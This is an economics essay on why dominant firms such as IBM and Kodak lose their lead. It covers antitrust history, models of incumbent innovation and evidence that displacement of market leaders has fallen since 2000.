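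Scholars disagree about how much unbundling mattered. The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly thinks it changed software "almost overnight" from a free good into something people bought and sold. Picker doubts that the new prices left newcomers much room. On a $1 million machine, the 3% cut gave the customer only $30,000 to spend on someone else's software and services. Packaged software sales were only $5.9 billion in 1987, against $14.2 billion for programming services, and Langlois says a large packaged-software industry could not develop until the PC arrived.

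Crandall and Jackson (2011), in *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries*, find it difficult to see how the suit could have contributed much to the industry's transformation. They list separate pricing among the government's aims but do not mention that IBM adopted it, an omission that Wu rightly criticises. Their stronger point is that the government's case was about mainframes, and engineers invented the modern microprocessor two years after the government sued. Officials in 1969 therefore could not have planned to make room for the PC.

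They also compare share prices. IBM's shares rose by 60% between January 1969 and January 1981, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 17%. Over the next ten years IBM's rose by 108% and the index by 240%. IBM outperformed the index during the suit and fell behind it afterwards. This is good evidence that the suit did not cripple IBM, but weak evidence about Wu's claim, because a contract that IBM signed cautiously in 1980 might not have hurt it much until 1985.

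### The contract with Microsoft

Bill Lowe, who headed the PC project, confirmed that IBM used other companies' parts to save time, and Wu accepts this as the main explanation for the open design. But saving time does not explain why IBM let Microsoft sell the PC's operating system to other companies, since an exclusive licence would have taken no longer to sign. That decision allowed Compaq and others to make compatible machines.

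Wu's explanation comes mostly from Joseph Porac, who studied the deal in detail. Porac found that IBM had bad experiences developing its own operating systems and did not want to manage this one. He also found an "antitrust phobia", which made IBM reluctant to control small suppliers in case somebody accused it of dominating the PC market. Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris say that IBM was wary of owning an operating system because software writers might sue.

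Stapp prefers Bill Gates's version, in which IBM gave up exclusivity for a better price. Gates said in a 1994 interview that Microsoft insisted on keeping the right to license the system to other manufacturers and in return charged IBM a low fixed fee with no royalty. Wu objects that a tiny company could not have dictated terms to IBM, and Gates had reason to remember himself as a shrewd negotiator. The low fee is still a plausible motive for IBM, and fear of a lawsuit may have made the trade easier to accept.

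Wu himself reports that IBM offered to buy CP/M, Microsoft's main competitor, outright, which weakens the idea that IBM was afraid to own an operating system. If its lawyers objected to owning the PC's operating system, they should have objected to that purchase too.

Langlois also replies that the PC appeared just as IBM was "savoring victory" over the government. But the PC launched in August 1981, five months before the government dropped the case, and IBM negotiated with Microsoft in 1980, during the trial and before Reagan took office. Langlois further argues that almost nobody in 1980 expected the PC to become the future of computing, so IBM saw no harm in leaving the operating system to Microsoft. This is hard to reconcile with the history by Bresnahan and colleagues, in which IBM entered the market partly because it feared that other firms would set the standard.

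IBM could have cared about the standard and still signed the contract. Wu notes that IBM expected its copyright in the ROM-BIOS, built-in software it had written itself, to stop others from making exact copies of the PC. If IBM thought this copyright protected it, an exclusive licence would have seemed unnecessary, so it need not have been afraid or stupid to sign. Compaq later got around the copyright by having engineers who had never seen IBM's code write software that did the same job.

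The evidence on Microsoft's shares is more direct. Gates offered IBM 10% of the company in 1986, and IBM declined. By one reporter's account, Lowe said IBM "didn't want to be seen as dominating the PC market too thoroughly". This supports Wu, although the suit had ended four years earlier, so IBM must have feared a new one. IBM's caution had limits, though. In late 1982 it spent $250 million on 12% of Intel, which made the PC's processor, to keep the company afloat.

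Wu also suggests that IBM set up independent units like the one that built the PC partly so that they could survive a break-up, but he cites no document for this motive. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by Stapp, says that IBM went into PCs because it was losing in minicomputers, which fits IBM's trouble with the Digital Equipment Corporation.

Even if Wu is right about all of these decisions, they explain only part of IBM's defeat. After the suit had ended, IBM reorganised the PC unit in 1985 and brought out the incompatible PS/2 in 1987. Langlois blames these internal decisions for the loss of the market. Fear of the law may have helped to give customers an alternative to IBM, and IBM's later decisions gave them a reason to switch to it.

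### What the suit may have cost

Langlois also thinks that antitrust can slow innovation, and Stapp repeats a similar argument by the legal scholar Richard Epstein. He says that IBM raised its prices during the suit because a smaller market share would weaken the government's case, and that it cut them to win customers back only after the suit ended. By Epstein's figures, IBM's share fell from about 50% in 1969, well below the 70% in press reports of 1967, to 37% in 1982.

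If Epstein is right, the suit cost IBM's customers money for years. It would also have had a large effect on IBM's conduct, which is awkward for Stapp, who uses Epstein's argument to help show that Wu's "policeman" explains little. High prices at IBM would have made it easier for smaller firms to survive, which is roughly what Wu says happened.

Earlier antitrust action may even have helped IBM dominate computers. Picker points out that a 1956 settlement kept AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, out of the computer business, and so removed what may have been the most technically advanced competitor IBM could have faced.

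### Kodak's two decrees

In 1915 a federal judge found that Kodak had monopolised amateur photography, largely by buying up its competitors and suppliers. Kodak appealed, then withdrew the appeal and accepted a consent decree in 1921. It had to sell parts of the businesses it had bought and could no longer sign exclusive contracts with dealers. It also had to put its own name on everything it made, so it could not make private-label film for shops to sell under their own brands.

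A second decree followed in 1954. Kodak sold about 90% of the colour film in the United States and included developing in the price, so it also had about 90% of the developing business. The decree required Kodak to share its processing technology and barred it from tying film sales to developing.

In May 1993 Kodak asked the court to end both decrees. The government opposed the request, but after a nine-day hearing the federal trial court in western New York agreed with Kodak in *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1994). The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the decision in *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1995). The decrees lapsed when the Justice Department decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Ends Longstanding Restraints Against Kodak*.

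The case depended on which market the judges used to measure Kodak's share. Kodak had 67% of American film sales by volume and 75% by value, and Fuji had 11% or 12% by volume. Across the United States, Western Europe and Japan together, Kodak had 36%, Fuji 34%, Konica 16%, Agfa 10% and 3M 4%. The judges chose the larger market because the foreign companies made film of similar quality, already sold it in the United States, and had spare capacity to send more if Kodak raised its prices.

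Kodak's economist, Jerry Hausman, estimated that a price rise of 5% would cost Kodak 10% of its sales, and the judges took this as a sign that it lacked power over prices. The government used the same estimate to argue the opposite. Economists call the ratio of the two percentages the elasticity of demand, here 2. A firm that sets its price to earn the most profit satisfies a standard formula:

(P − C) / P = 1 / e

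P is the price, C is the cost of making one more unit, and e is the elasticity. If e is 2, the cost is half the price. Suppose a roll of film sells for $4 and costs $2 to make, and Kodak sells 100 rolls. It earns $200 before its fixed costs. If it raises the price to $4.20 and sells 90 rolls, it earns $198. The increase would reduce its profit only because Kodak already charges the most profitable price, which is twice the cost.

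The judges answered that film required expensive factories and that Kodak spent 8% or 9% of its revenue on research, so a price well above the cost of one more roll did not prove a monopoly. They also noted that Kodak's film cost only about 4.5% more than Fuji's in smaller shops and less than 1% more in large discount stores, down from 6.3% there five years earlier. The appeals court admitted that another judge might have weighed the evidence differently.

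Digital photography played no part in this reasoning, and the Second Circuit does not mention it. The trial judge did discuss camcorders, since Kodak's research showed that a household bought 30% less film in the first year after getting one. But economists for both sides agreed to count only colour print film in the market. Film sales did not begin to fall until 2001.

The law did little to cause Kodak's collapse. The two decrees restricted how it sold film and developing, but neither stopped it from making digital cameras, and both ended about six years before the crisis. Kodak's chief executive, George Fisher, and other managers testified that the decrees hampered innovation, but they had an interest in getting rid of them.

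The decrees may have done more in the markets they covered. By the early 1990s Kodak had about 30% of the developing business, a share it had rebuilt largely by buying other companies. In film, the ban on exclusive contracts let shops that sold Kodak sell Fuji as well. A buyer for the shops on American military bases testified that Kodak had offered a premium to stock only its film, which suggests what Kodak might have done elsewhere without the ban. Yet more than seventy years after the first decree, Kodak had two-thirds of American film sales. The decrees helped rivals compete but did not end Kodak's lead, which digital cameras eventually made worthless.

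### Why the argument is hard to settle

Each of these episodes happened once, so nobody can test when IBM would have unbundled if it had not been under investigation in 1968. Other computer makers are not a good comparison, because most of them also bundled and IBM's decision changed the market for all of them.

The threat of a lawsuit may also leave little written evidence. Watson wrote that the case "began to color everything we did". According to the journalist Paul Carroll, IBM's lawyers decided what people could say in meetings, and nobody could meaningfully discuss the company's market share. People working under such rules were unlikely to write down that they were giving up a market for fear of the government, so a lack of documents is weak evidence against Wu.

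Wu often argues from things IBM did not do, such as buying Microsoft, but almost any restraint by a company being sued can look like fear of the law. Stronger evidence would be a lawyer advising against something the business wanted, or a manager giving the law as a reason. Marshall's advice on software and Lowe's remark about Microsoft's shares are evidence of this kind. The 1980 contract is not, because Porac and the others infer fear from circumstances that a low price or misplaced confidence in the BIOS could also explain.

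### What each reading means for waiting

Suppose leaders in some industry have been displaced at a rate of 10% a year, so a leader lasts ten years on average. If Langlois is right, that rate comes from competition and would be much the same without antitrust suits. A government that waited would save the cost of litigation, an estimated $16.8 million for the government in the IBM case, and avoid effects like the higher prices Epstein describes.

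If Wu is right, the 10% already includes the effect of the law. Perhaps four points of it come from leaders who hold back because they fear a suit. If the government announced that it would never sue, the rate could then fall to 6%, and a leader would last almost 17 years on average. The past record would be a poor guide to that situation, because those leaders had reason to fear a suit.

On Wu's reading, waiting can still work if the government is ready to act. He thinks a suit must threaten something serious, such as a break-up, to change a firm's behaviour. He also warns that a suit weakens the company it targets, so suing makes sense only if other firms can use the room this creates.

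The legal threat also depends on a possible violation. IBM gave up bundling because its general counsel thought the company would lose in court. A company whose lawyers had no such worry would have much less reason to hold back, and so would an AI agent that had acquired its wealth and contracts lawfully.

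## Why do dominant firms not simply adopt the new technology?

A dominant firm usually has more money than the newcomers that threaten it, experienced engineers, and a name customers know. IBM and Kodak used these advantages to build the new products themselves, and antitrust law did little to stop them, yet both lost their lead. Economists have tried to explain such failures by comparing what a leader and a newcomer would each gain from the same invention, while management scholars have looked at how large companies choose projects and organise their engineers.

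### What the leader already earns

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to develop something new, because it already earns a profit from the old product. Suppose it earns 10 a year, and a new product that makes the old one worthless would earn 16. The monopolist would gain only 6 by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full 16. If development costs the equivalent of 8 a year, only the newcomer will develop it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

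*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, sets out Arrow's assumptions. Arrow assumed that an invention makes an existing product cheaper to produce, and that a perfect and permanent patent protects the invention from imitators. He called such an invention drastic if its owner could charge the most profitable price and still undercut anyone using the old method.

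Suppose the number of buyers is 100 minus the price in dollars, and the old method costs $60 a unit. A monopolist using it charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. If a new method cuts the cost to $40, the monopolist will charge $70, sell 30 units and earn $900, a gain of $500. An outsider with the new method has to charge just under $60, or firms using the old method could undercut it. It sells 40 units and earns about $800. The outsider earns less than the monopolist would but gains more from the invention, because it had no profit to lose. If the new method cost only $10 a unit, it would be drastic, because its owner's most profitable price would be $55, which nobody using the old method could match.

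The argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate is weaker for new products than for cheaper production methods. Firms that sell slightly different products all earn some profit, so a smaller competitor also has something to lose. A monopolist can also sell the old and new products side by side and charge different customers different prices, which may earn it more than an entrant could make from the new product alone. Gilbert therefore finds no general rule that a monopolist has less reason to develop new products.

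Arrow also assumed that the monopolist was safe from competition. If it ignored the invention, nobody else would use it, and the monopolist would keep earning its 10 a year. But Kodak could not keep its film profits by refusing to make digital cameras.

### What the leader would lose to a rival

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist who knows that an entrant will get a new product if the monopolist does not. Suppose the monopolist earns 14 if it owns both products. If the entrant gets the new one, competition leaves the monopolist with 5 and the entrant with 6. The monopolist would pay up to 9 for the new product (14 minus 5), while the entrant would pay no more than 6. The monopolist therefore outbids the entrant and keeps its monopoly, a result known as the pre-emption effect.

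The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let M be the incumbent's profit with both products, and let I and E be the incumbent's and entrant's profits if they compete. The incumbent will pay up to M − I for the new product, and the entrant will pay up to E. The incumbent will pay more whenever M − I is greater than E, or equivalently, whenever M is greater than I + E. So it outbids the entrant whenever competition lowers total profit, as it usually does, because rivals cut prices to take each other's customers.

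Diseconomies of scope like those at IBM can reverse the result. If quarrels between divisions reduced the incumbent's 14 to 10, it would pay at most 5 for the new product, and the entrant would win with a bid of 6.

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a monopolist could win the patent even if it was worse at research than the entrant. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this happens only if nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents can be sold, the more efficient entrant always wins the race, but the monopoly can still survive. In the example, an entrant that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent for 7 or 8, and both would be better off than if they competed. The incumbent would then still own both products.

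### When nobody knows who will succeed

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a firm that spends enough is sure to get the patent. They thought that their conclusion would also hold if research were uncertain, but Jennifer Reinganum showed that it might not. In Reinganum (1982), *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (published as a journal article in 1983), spending more on research only improves a firm's chance of making the discovery.

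In a simplified example, the new product is drastic and earns 16 for whoever patents it. The incumbent keeps the 10 it already earns only if neither firm succeeds. If both succeed, each has an even chance of getting the patent. The table gives each firm's average gain from certain success rather than certain failure.

| Rival's chance of success | Incumbent's gain | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|
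| 0% | 6 | 16 |
| 50% | 7 | 12 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 |

If the rival has no chance, the gains are the same as in Arrow's example. If the rival is certain to succeed, the incumbent will lose its old profit whatever it does, so the two firms gain equally. In the middle row, an incumbent that succeeds gets 12 on average, but one that fails still has an even chance of keeping its 10, which is worth 5, so its gain from succeeding is 7. The entrant also gets 12 on average if it succeeds but nothing if it fails, so its gain is 12.

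When the outcome is uncertain, the entrant has more to gain and will spend more on research. Reinganum concluded that the incumbent would lose the patent more often than not, and that lasting monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery had suggested.

This reversal is clearest for drastic inventions, where the winner takes the whole market. If the old product can still compete, the incumbent also wants to avoid sharing the market, and either effect may be stronger. The outcome also depends on how much past research helps. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that in models without uncertainty, even a tiny lead can be enough to keep a rival out. If past work does not improve a firm's chance of a discovery today, no firm can pull ahead. Most real research probably falls between these two cases, since experience helps but does not guarantee success.

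Uncertainty also means some leaders will lose through bad luck. Bresnahan and colleagues accept this but do not think it explains enough. An unlucky leader could still copy the winner's product and use its own brand and shops to overtake it, as IBM had often done.

### Firms led by their best customers

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued that well-run companies could miss a new technology by listening to their customers. He studied makers of hard disk drives because few industries changed as fast.

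Each new generation of drives used smaller disks, which at first held less data and cost more per unit of storage. The established makers sold to manufacturers of larger computers, who wanted more capacity and had no use for the small drives. New companies sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers. The drives then improved faster than the needs of the larger computers grew. Once the small drives were good enough for larger computers too, the established makers had to catch up with companies that had been making them for years.

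Seagate, which led in 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive by 1985. It showed them to its main customers, including IBM, who wanted more capacity than the new drives offered. Managers reduced their sales forecasts and dropped the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company, then sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers, and Seagate did not begin selling its own until 1988.

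Seagate's managers asked their largest customers what products to make, which is a normal and usually sensible practice. But those customers could not tell Seagate what buyers of a different kind of computer would want. Christensen advised firms to give products for such buyers to a separate unit, small enough to be pleased with small orders, much as IBM had done with the PC.

In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant decides when to enter the market, and the incumbent decides whether and when to switch technologies. By entering early or by waiting, the entrant can sometimes delay or prevent the switch.

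Critics have challenged Christensen's choice of cases. Looking only at newcomers that won cannot show how many similar newcomers failed, or how many leaders adapted without attracting attention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes a test of 77 examples that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used. The researchers interviewed 82 experts on these cases. Of those experts, 58% were academics and 14% had taken part in the industries, according to Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2017).

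The experts considered whether the leading firms had been improving their products, whether those improvements exceeded what customers needed, whether the firms could have responded to the newcomer, and whether they then floundered. Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, met all four conditions. The experts made these judgements years after the events, and a case may be instructive even if it misses one condition. But the theory fits so few of its own examples that it is a poor guide to which leading firms will fall.

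### Firms built around the old product

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, looked at small changes that established firms should have found easy to copy. They distinguished a product's components from its architecture, the way those components fit and work together. For example, a ceiling fan and a portable fan both have blades and a motor, but the portable fan has to be compact, and its parts affect one another differently. A company with long experience making ceiling fans would understand every part of the portable one but might still design it badly.

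Henderson and Clark argued that a company gradually organises itself around the architecture of its main product. One team designs the motor and another the blades, and each learns which questions to ask the other and which it can ignore. This saves a lot of time while the design stays the same. When the architecture changes, the teams keep asking the old questions. The company may not realise that its knowledge of how the components fit together is out of date, because its knowledge of the components themselves is still good.

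Their evidence came from makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuits on silicon chips. In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which pressed a pattern, called a mask, against the silicon. Kasper also offered a model that could leave a small gap between the two, which reduced damage to the mask, but customers rarely used it that way. Canon then brought out a machine designed to work with a gap. Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of their own. They recognised the parts but missed the changes in how the parts worked together, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

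*The Other Disruption* (2017) contrasts this with Christensen's theory. The aligner industry went through four waves of such change while prices stayed stable, so the newcomers did not win by starting with a cheap, inferior product. Established aligner makers spent more than newcomers on small improvements, but their research on radical ones was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. More money or a stronger incentive to innovate would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

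### How much delay does each explanation account for?

The economist Mitsuru Igami tried to separate these causes in the hard disk industry, which Christensen had made famous. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) covers the years 1981 to 1998, when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch drives in desktop computers. Its data come from annual trade reports that recorded which companies made which drives, along with prices and quantities. Across all the changes in disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years later than entrants, according to Igami's 2013 draft.

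Igami first estimated how readily buyers would replace an old drive with a new one, which determines how far an incumbent's new drives would reduce sales of its old ones. He then worked out production costs, and from these the profit each company would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, he modelled companies deciding each year whether to leave the industry, carry on as before, or pay to adopt the new drive, while trying to anticipate their rivals. He looked for the adoption costs that best explained what the real companies had done.

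He could then simulate the industry's history with one cause removed. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into two independent companies, one making old drives and the other free to make new ones. To remove pre-emption, he had companies ignore the effect of their own decisions on their rivals. The figures below, from the draft, give the average gap over the first half of the period between the percentage of entrants and the percentage of incumbents that had adopted the new drive.

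| Simulation | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All causes included | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Equal adoption costs | 51.7 |

Cannibalisation accounted for about half the gap in the draft and at least 57% in the published article. Incumbents would have been slower still without the incentive to pre-empt rivals, but that incentive lasted only until the market filled. An incumbent's yearly chance of adopting the new drive reached 37% in 1988 and then fell to about 1%, because a dozen companies were already making it and another maker would have earned too little to cover the cost.

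Igami also found that adoption cost incumbents less than half as much as it cost entrants, 1.99 against 4.60 on the model's scale. But the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up a company, and an entrant that gave up could recover about 4.00 of it. That left a net cost of only 0.60, and Igami thought entrants might have been better at the innovation itself, despite their higher initial cost. He could not calculate a margin of error for these costs.

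The companies in his model also foresee demand perfectly, so none can misjudge the market as Seagate did. Such a mistake would instead appear as a high cost of adoption. The low cost he found for incumbents suggests that mistakes were not large overall, although experience in making drives may have offset them.

The hard disk industry was also far from a monopoly, with 178 manufacturers over 23 years. An incumbent that deterred a newcomer shared the benefit with its rivals, whereas a single dominant firm would have kept all of it and so might have adopted the new technology sooner. The 57% is therefore a good estimate for disk drives but only a rough guide to a company like Kodak. Igami and Nathan Yang found the same trade-off among hamburger chains in Canada, where a new restaurant takes customers from the chain's other branches but may keep a competitor out of the area.

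### When incumbents survive

Dominant firms have done best against new technology under the following conditions. Meeting one of them does not guarantee survival, and a firm can survive but lose its dominance, as Fujifilm did.

1. The new technology uses assets the incumbent already has. Fujifilm could sell its film base to makers of flat screens, and Meta could show short videos to people who already used Instagram. The asset also has to suit the new business, as IBM's cautious reputation did only at first. Kasper's knowledge of aligners misled its engineers when the design changed.

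2. One authority can override internal factions. IBM's senior managers did this to build the System/360. Such an authority helps only if it supports the new business for long enough. Microsoft set up a separate group for Internet software in the 1990s, which grew to more than 4,000 people, and then merged it back into the company. Bresnahan and colleagues point out that Microsoft won the browser market but gave up profitable opportunities in other Internet businesses.

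3. The incumbent can buy or block the entrant. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* lists Android and YouTube among Google's purchases, and Seagate bought Conner Peripherals in 1996. An incumbent can also hire the inventor. Akcigit and Goldschlag, in *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?*, followed more than 760,000 American inventors and found that those who joined established firms earned about 13% more than those who joined young ones, while their inventive output fell by 6% to 11%. This fits their theory that incumbents sometimes hire inventors and leave their ideas unused, though large firms may simply give inventors other work to do. Contracts that keep the entrant away from customers can also protect a leader, but they carry more legal risk, as Google found when it lost its case over search.

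## How often are dominant firms displaced, and is it becoming rarer?

People remember IBM, Kodak and MySpace because they fell. Their histories show how a leader can lose its place, but not how often leaders do. Suppose 1,000 firms lead their markets, 3% of the remaining leaders lose their places each year, and writers produce books about the three most dramatic falls each year. After ten years, a reader could know 30 stories of leaders that fell and nothing about the 737 firms that never lost their lead.

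To estimate the rate, a researcher has to list the leaders of many industries before knowing what became of them, then follow every one. A popular shortcut is to compare the Fortune 500, a magazine's list of the largest American companies by revenue, in two different years. The economist Mark Perry compared 1955 with 2019 and saw turnover speeding up, but Mind Matters (2021) calls the idea of faster turnover largely a myth. The list is also a poor guide to dominance. A firm can drop off it by merging, or because companies in other industries grew faster, and still dominate its own market. A firm can also stay on the list after losing its dominance, as IBM has for decades since it lost control of the PC.

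### Leaving the top four

*Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) ranks the firms in each American industry by sales and calculates the chance that a firm in the top four will no longer be there four years later. That chance rose for several decades from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. James Bessen, the economist who led the work, wrote that it fell from over 20% to around 10%, in an essay quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*.

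Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to* reported that the researchers had measured a leading firm's chance of losing its position within one year. *Declining Industrial Disruption*, the researchers' own summary by Bessen, Denk and colleagues, gives the period as four years, as does Bessen's later writing. A 10% chance each year would mean that a leader lasts nine or ten years on average, while a 10% chance every four years implies about 38 years.

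The size of the fall also depends on the industry and the starting date. In banking, the four-year rate was 14.9% in the 1990s and 10.1% in the 2010s, a smaller drop than the average. Turnover among the 100 largest firms also fell after 2000, to levels last seen in the 1970s, according to Michel's summary of the working paper, so the high turnover of the late 1990s may have been the exception. Easterbrook argued in the early 1980s that monopoly usually corrects itself, and Christensen published *The Innovator's Dilemma* in 1997. Both wrote while leaders were being displaced increasingly often, and the trend reversed a few years after Christensen's book came out.

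Bessen and colleagues also found that leading firms were displaced more often where markups, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs, were higher. Economists often read high markups as a sign of weak competition, but the finding fits Aghion and Howitt's model, in which a larger profit makes the leader's position more valuable and so draws more research from outsiders. It also fits Schumpeter's remark that a single seller lasts only if it does not behave like a monopolist. The finding is a correlation, and some fast-changing industries may have both high markups and frequent turnover. Still, it suggests that a regulator who looks for durable dominance only where markups are high may miss it.

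### Software that rivals cannot buy

The researchers attribute most of the fall in displacement to software that large firms develop for their own use. *Why disruptive innovation has declined since 2000* (Bessen, 2022) uses Walmart to explain why. A shop mostly learns whether a product is good by stocking it and seeing whether customers return it, so an independent shop must either offer a small selection or risk selling bad goods. An ordinary chain learns once for all its branches but largely ignores local tastes. Walmart's software shares what each store learns and also lets managers adjust to local demand. Walmart can therefore offer far more choice at low cost, with over 100,000 items in each store, and a newcomer with one clever idea has to match the whole system.

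Walmart overtook Sears and Kmart in the 1990s with the help of this software, which then protected its lead. So some of the displacement in that decade came from firms that have been hard to displace since. In social networks and smartphones, too, the leaders changed quickly at first, and then Facebook, Apple and Google held long leads.

Firms outside the software industry spent $19 billion on internal software in 1985 and now spend more than $240 billion a year, with large firms accounting for most of the increase. Bessen and colleagues compared the top firms in each industry with the next tier and found that the gap in software spending widened greatly around 2000, when displacement began to fall. The gaps in acquisitions, research spending and lobbying did not change at the same time, so the researchers doubt that these caused the fall in displacement.

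The evidence against acquisitions as an explanation is weaker than it looks. Michel reports that the top four firms' rate of acquisitions peaked in the mid-1990s and then held at about 0.6 a year. But Instagram and a regional warehouse company each add one to that count. If leaders bought fewer firms but chose the ones most likely to displace them, the count would not show the change in targets.

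The link with software could also run the other way, since a firm that expects to lead for another 20 years has more reason to build expensive systems. Bessen's *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* addressed this problem in a related study of industry concentration, the share of sales that goes to the largest firms. It used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the part of software spending explained by an outside factor that should not otherwise affect the leaders' success. It found a strong link between firms' own software and rising concentration. The method fails if the outside factor helps leaders in some other way, which is hard to rule out.

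### Followers who cannot catch up

The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates include rising markups and fewer new firms in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism*. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, firms' profits also rose from about 6% of American GDP in 1980 to about 12% in the early 2010s.

Akcigit and Ates's model has two firms in each market, a leader and a follower, who compete to improve their products. The follower can catch up through its own research or through knowledge diffusion, which means learning from the leader, for example when a patent expires. Akcigit and Ates started the model from 1980 conditions and introduced four possible causes, one at a time, to see which reproduced what happened next. Weaker diffusion matched the facts best. When followers learn less from leaders, they fall further behind. They then have less hope of winning and spend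 less on research, and potential newcomers give up.

Patent evidence gives this some support. Firms increasingly cite their own earlier patents instead of other companies', and the firms with the most patents hold a growing share of the total. *Mega Firms and New Technology* gives two possible explanations for the second trend. Large firms may be building "patent thickets", overlapping patents that make it hard for anyone else to work in a field, or they may have become the best inventors.

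Akcigit and Ates date the decline in start-ups from around 1980, while Bessen and colleagues find that leading firms were displaced increasingly often until 2000. Both can be right if existing companies, such as Walmart, did much of the displacing in those 20 years, so a shortage of start-ups does not necessarily make leaders safe.

In *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown*, Olmstead-Rumsey (2022) measured how often industries got a new largest firm, using American companies listed on the stock market. In the late 1990s this happened in 15% of industries each year, and the rate has since fallen to 9%. She blames the decline on the quality of the challengers' ideas. The average leader's share of its industry's sales rose from around 40% in the 1990s to over 50% in 2017.

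She then used the change in a firm's share price when a patent was approved to estimate how much that patent added to the value of the firm's existing patents. Her data covered 1.3 million patents. Smaller firms' patents added more on average than the leaders' did, and this difference grew during the 1990s but shrank after 2000. She found the same pattern when she counted citations, which do not depend on the stock market, so falling share prices in the dot-com crash do not seem to explain the decline. The pattern also appeared among firms listed for at least 20 years, so the ageing of companies does not explain it.

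She argues that computers and the internet gave smaller firms an unusual number of openings in the 1990s, and that these ran out. In her model, this change alone accounts for the whole rise in concentration. Smaller firms cut their research because they are less likely to win, and leaders increase theirs slightly. Weaker challengers could therefore have caused the change, but the result does not rule out other causes, as she acknowledges for the productivity slowdown.

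Other researchers dispute the evidence from patents. By one common measure, a patent is disruptive if later inventors cite it without citing the older work it built on. Several studies have found such patents becoming rarer, but Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?*, corrected for a bias in the measure and found that highly disruptive patents have become more numerous since 1980. If so, leaders are lasting longer despite plentiful new technology. Bresnahan saw the same pattern in the PC industry.

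If Olmstead-Rumsey is right, the displacement rate should rise again when another technology with many uses arrives. Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2023) found that small firms gained on large ones during broad waves of new technology over 70 years, and they count the recent expansion of AI as such a wave. If Bessen is right, the result depends on who can use the new technology, and large firms that build it into private systems could become even harder to displace. Bessen therefore recommends making dominant firms license their software and data to others, as courts have sometimes required with patents.

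### A century of concentration

Concentration has been rising for much longer than displacement has been falling. *Patenting with the stars* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2023) cites research by Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann that found an increase in concentration over the past hundred years. Concentration therefore rose both when leaders were being displaced more often, between 1970 and 2000, and when they were being displaced less often. The top firms' share of sales can grow while the names at the top keep changing, so a rising share does not prove that any particular firm is secure.

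An older line of research, which the economist Dennis Mueller began in the 1970s, measures how long unusually high profits last. In the simplest model, a firm keeps a fixed fraction of its advantage each year. A firm that earns 10 percentage points more than average and keeps half its advantage each year will be 2.5 points ahead after two years. If it keeps 80%, it will still be more than 3 points ahead after five. Mueller found that high profits tended to shrink towards the average, but some differences between firms remained.

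More recent work on persistence only partly agrees with Bessen's account. The management scholar Bennett found that one measure of how long strong performance lasts peaked in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000 and then recovered, which roughly matches Bessen's account from the mid-1980s on. But he also found that since the 1970s, firms in the top ranks have become more likely to still be there the following year, which conflicts with Bessen's finding that turnover increased until 2000.

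The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, found much more movement. According to the Financial Times' *Superstar companies also feel the threat of disruption*, about half of the top 10% of companies fell out of that group in each business cycle, and 40% of those fell to the bottom 10%. However, the institute ranked firms by their profit after the cost of capital, so a large bank or oil company can fall from the top to the bottom in a few bad years without losing its customers. The figure is therefore a better measure of changes in profitability than of lost dominance.

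### What the industry figures miss

Most of these studies use national sales, although many customers can only buy locally. Suppose 100 towns each have a single shop, and a chain opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade. The largest shop's share in each town falls from 100% to 50%, while the chain's national share rises from zero to 50%. Customers have more choice, even though national concentration has risen. Olmstead-Rumsey notes that some economists have found this pattern in the United States, with local concentration falling while national concentration rose. This is a good reason not to use national concentration to measure harm to customers. It is less relevant to displacement, because the chain could still be very hard to remove.

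The figures can also leave out foreign competitors. Kodak's share of film sales, for example, nearly halved when judges counted Western Europe and Japan as well as the United States. One study found that concentration in American manufacturing was stable once foreign firms were included, though another found that it still rose.

Leaders may also last because they keep improving. Research that Olmstead-Rumsey cites found that existing firms account for most US employment growth, mainly by improving their products, and that less than a quarter of the growth between 2003 and 2013 came from firms taking over others' products. Such leaders may serve customers well. But in her own data, leaders' improvements are smaller on average than their challengers', so the economy may still lose something when challengers give up.

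The most important gap in the displacement figures is that they can miss disruption by new products from outside an industry. Statisticians sort firms by industry code, and a firm can stay in the top four of its code while the whole industry collapses. Bessen and colleagues give the example of newspapers, which new technology has disrupted as an entire industry. A study of film makers alone could have missed Kodak's fall in the same way. The displacement rate may therefore have fallen because threats now come more often from other industries, but the available figures cannot confirm or rule this out.

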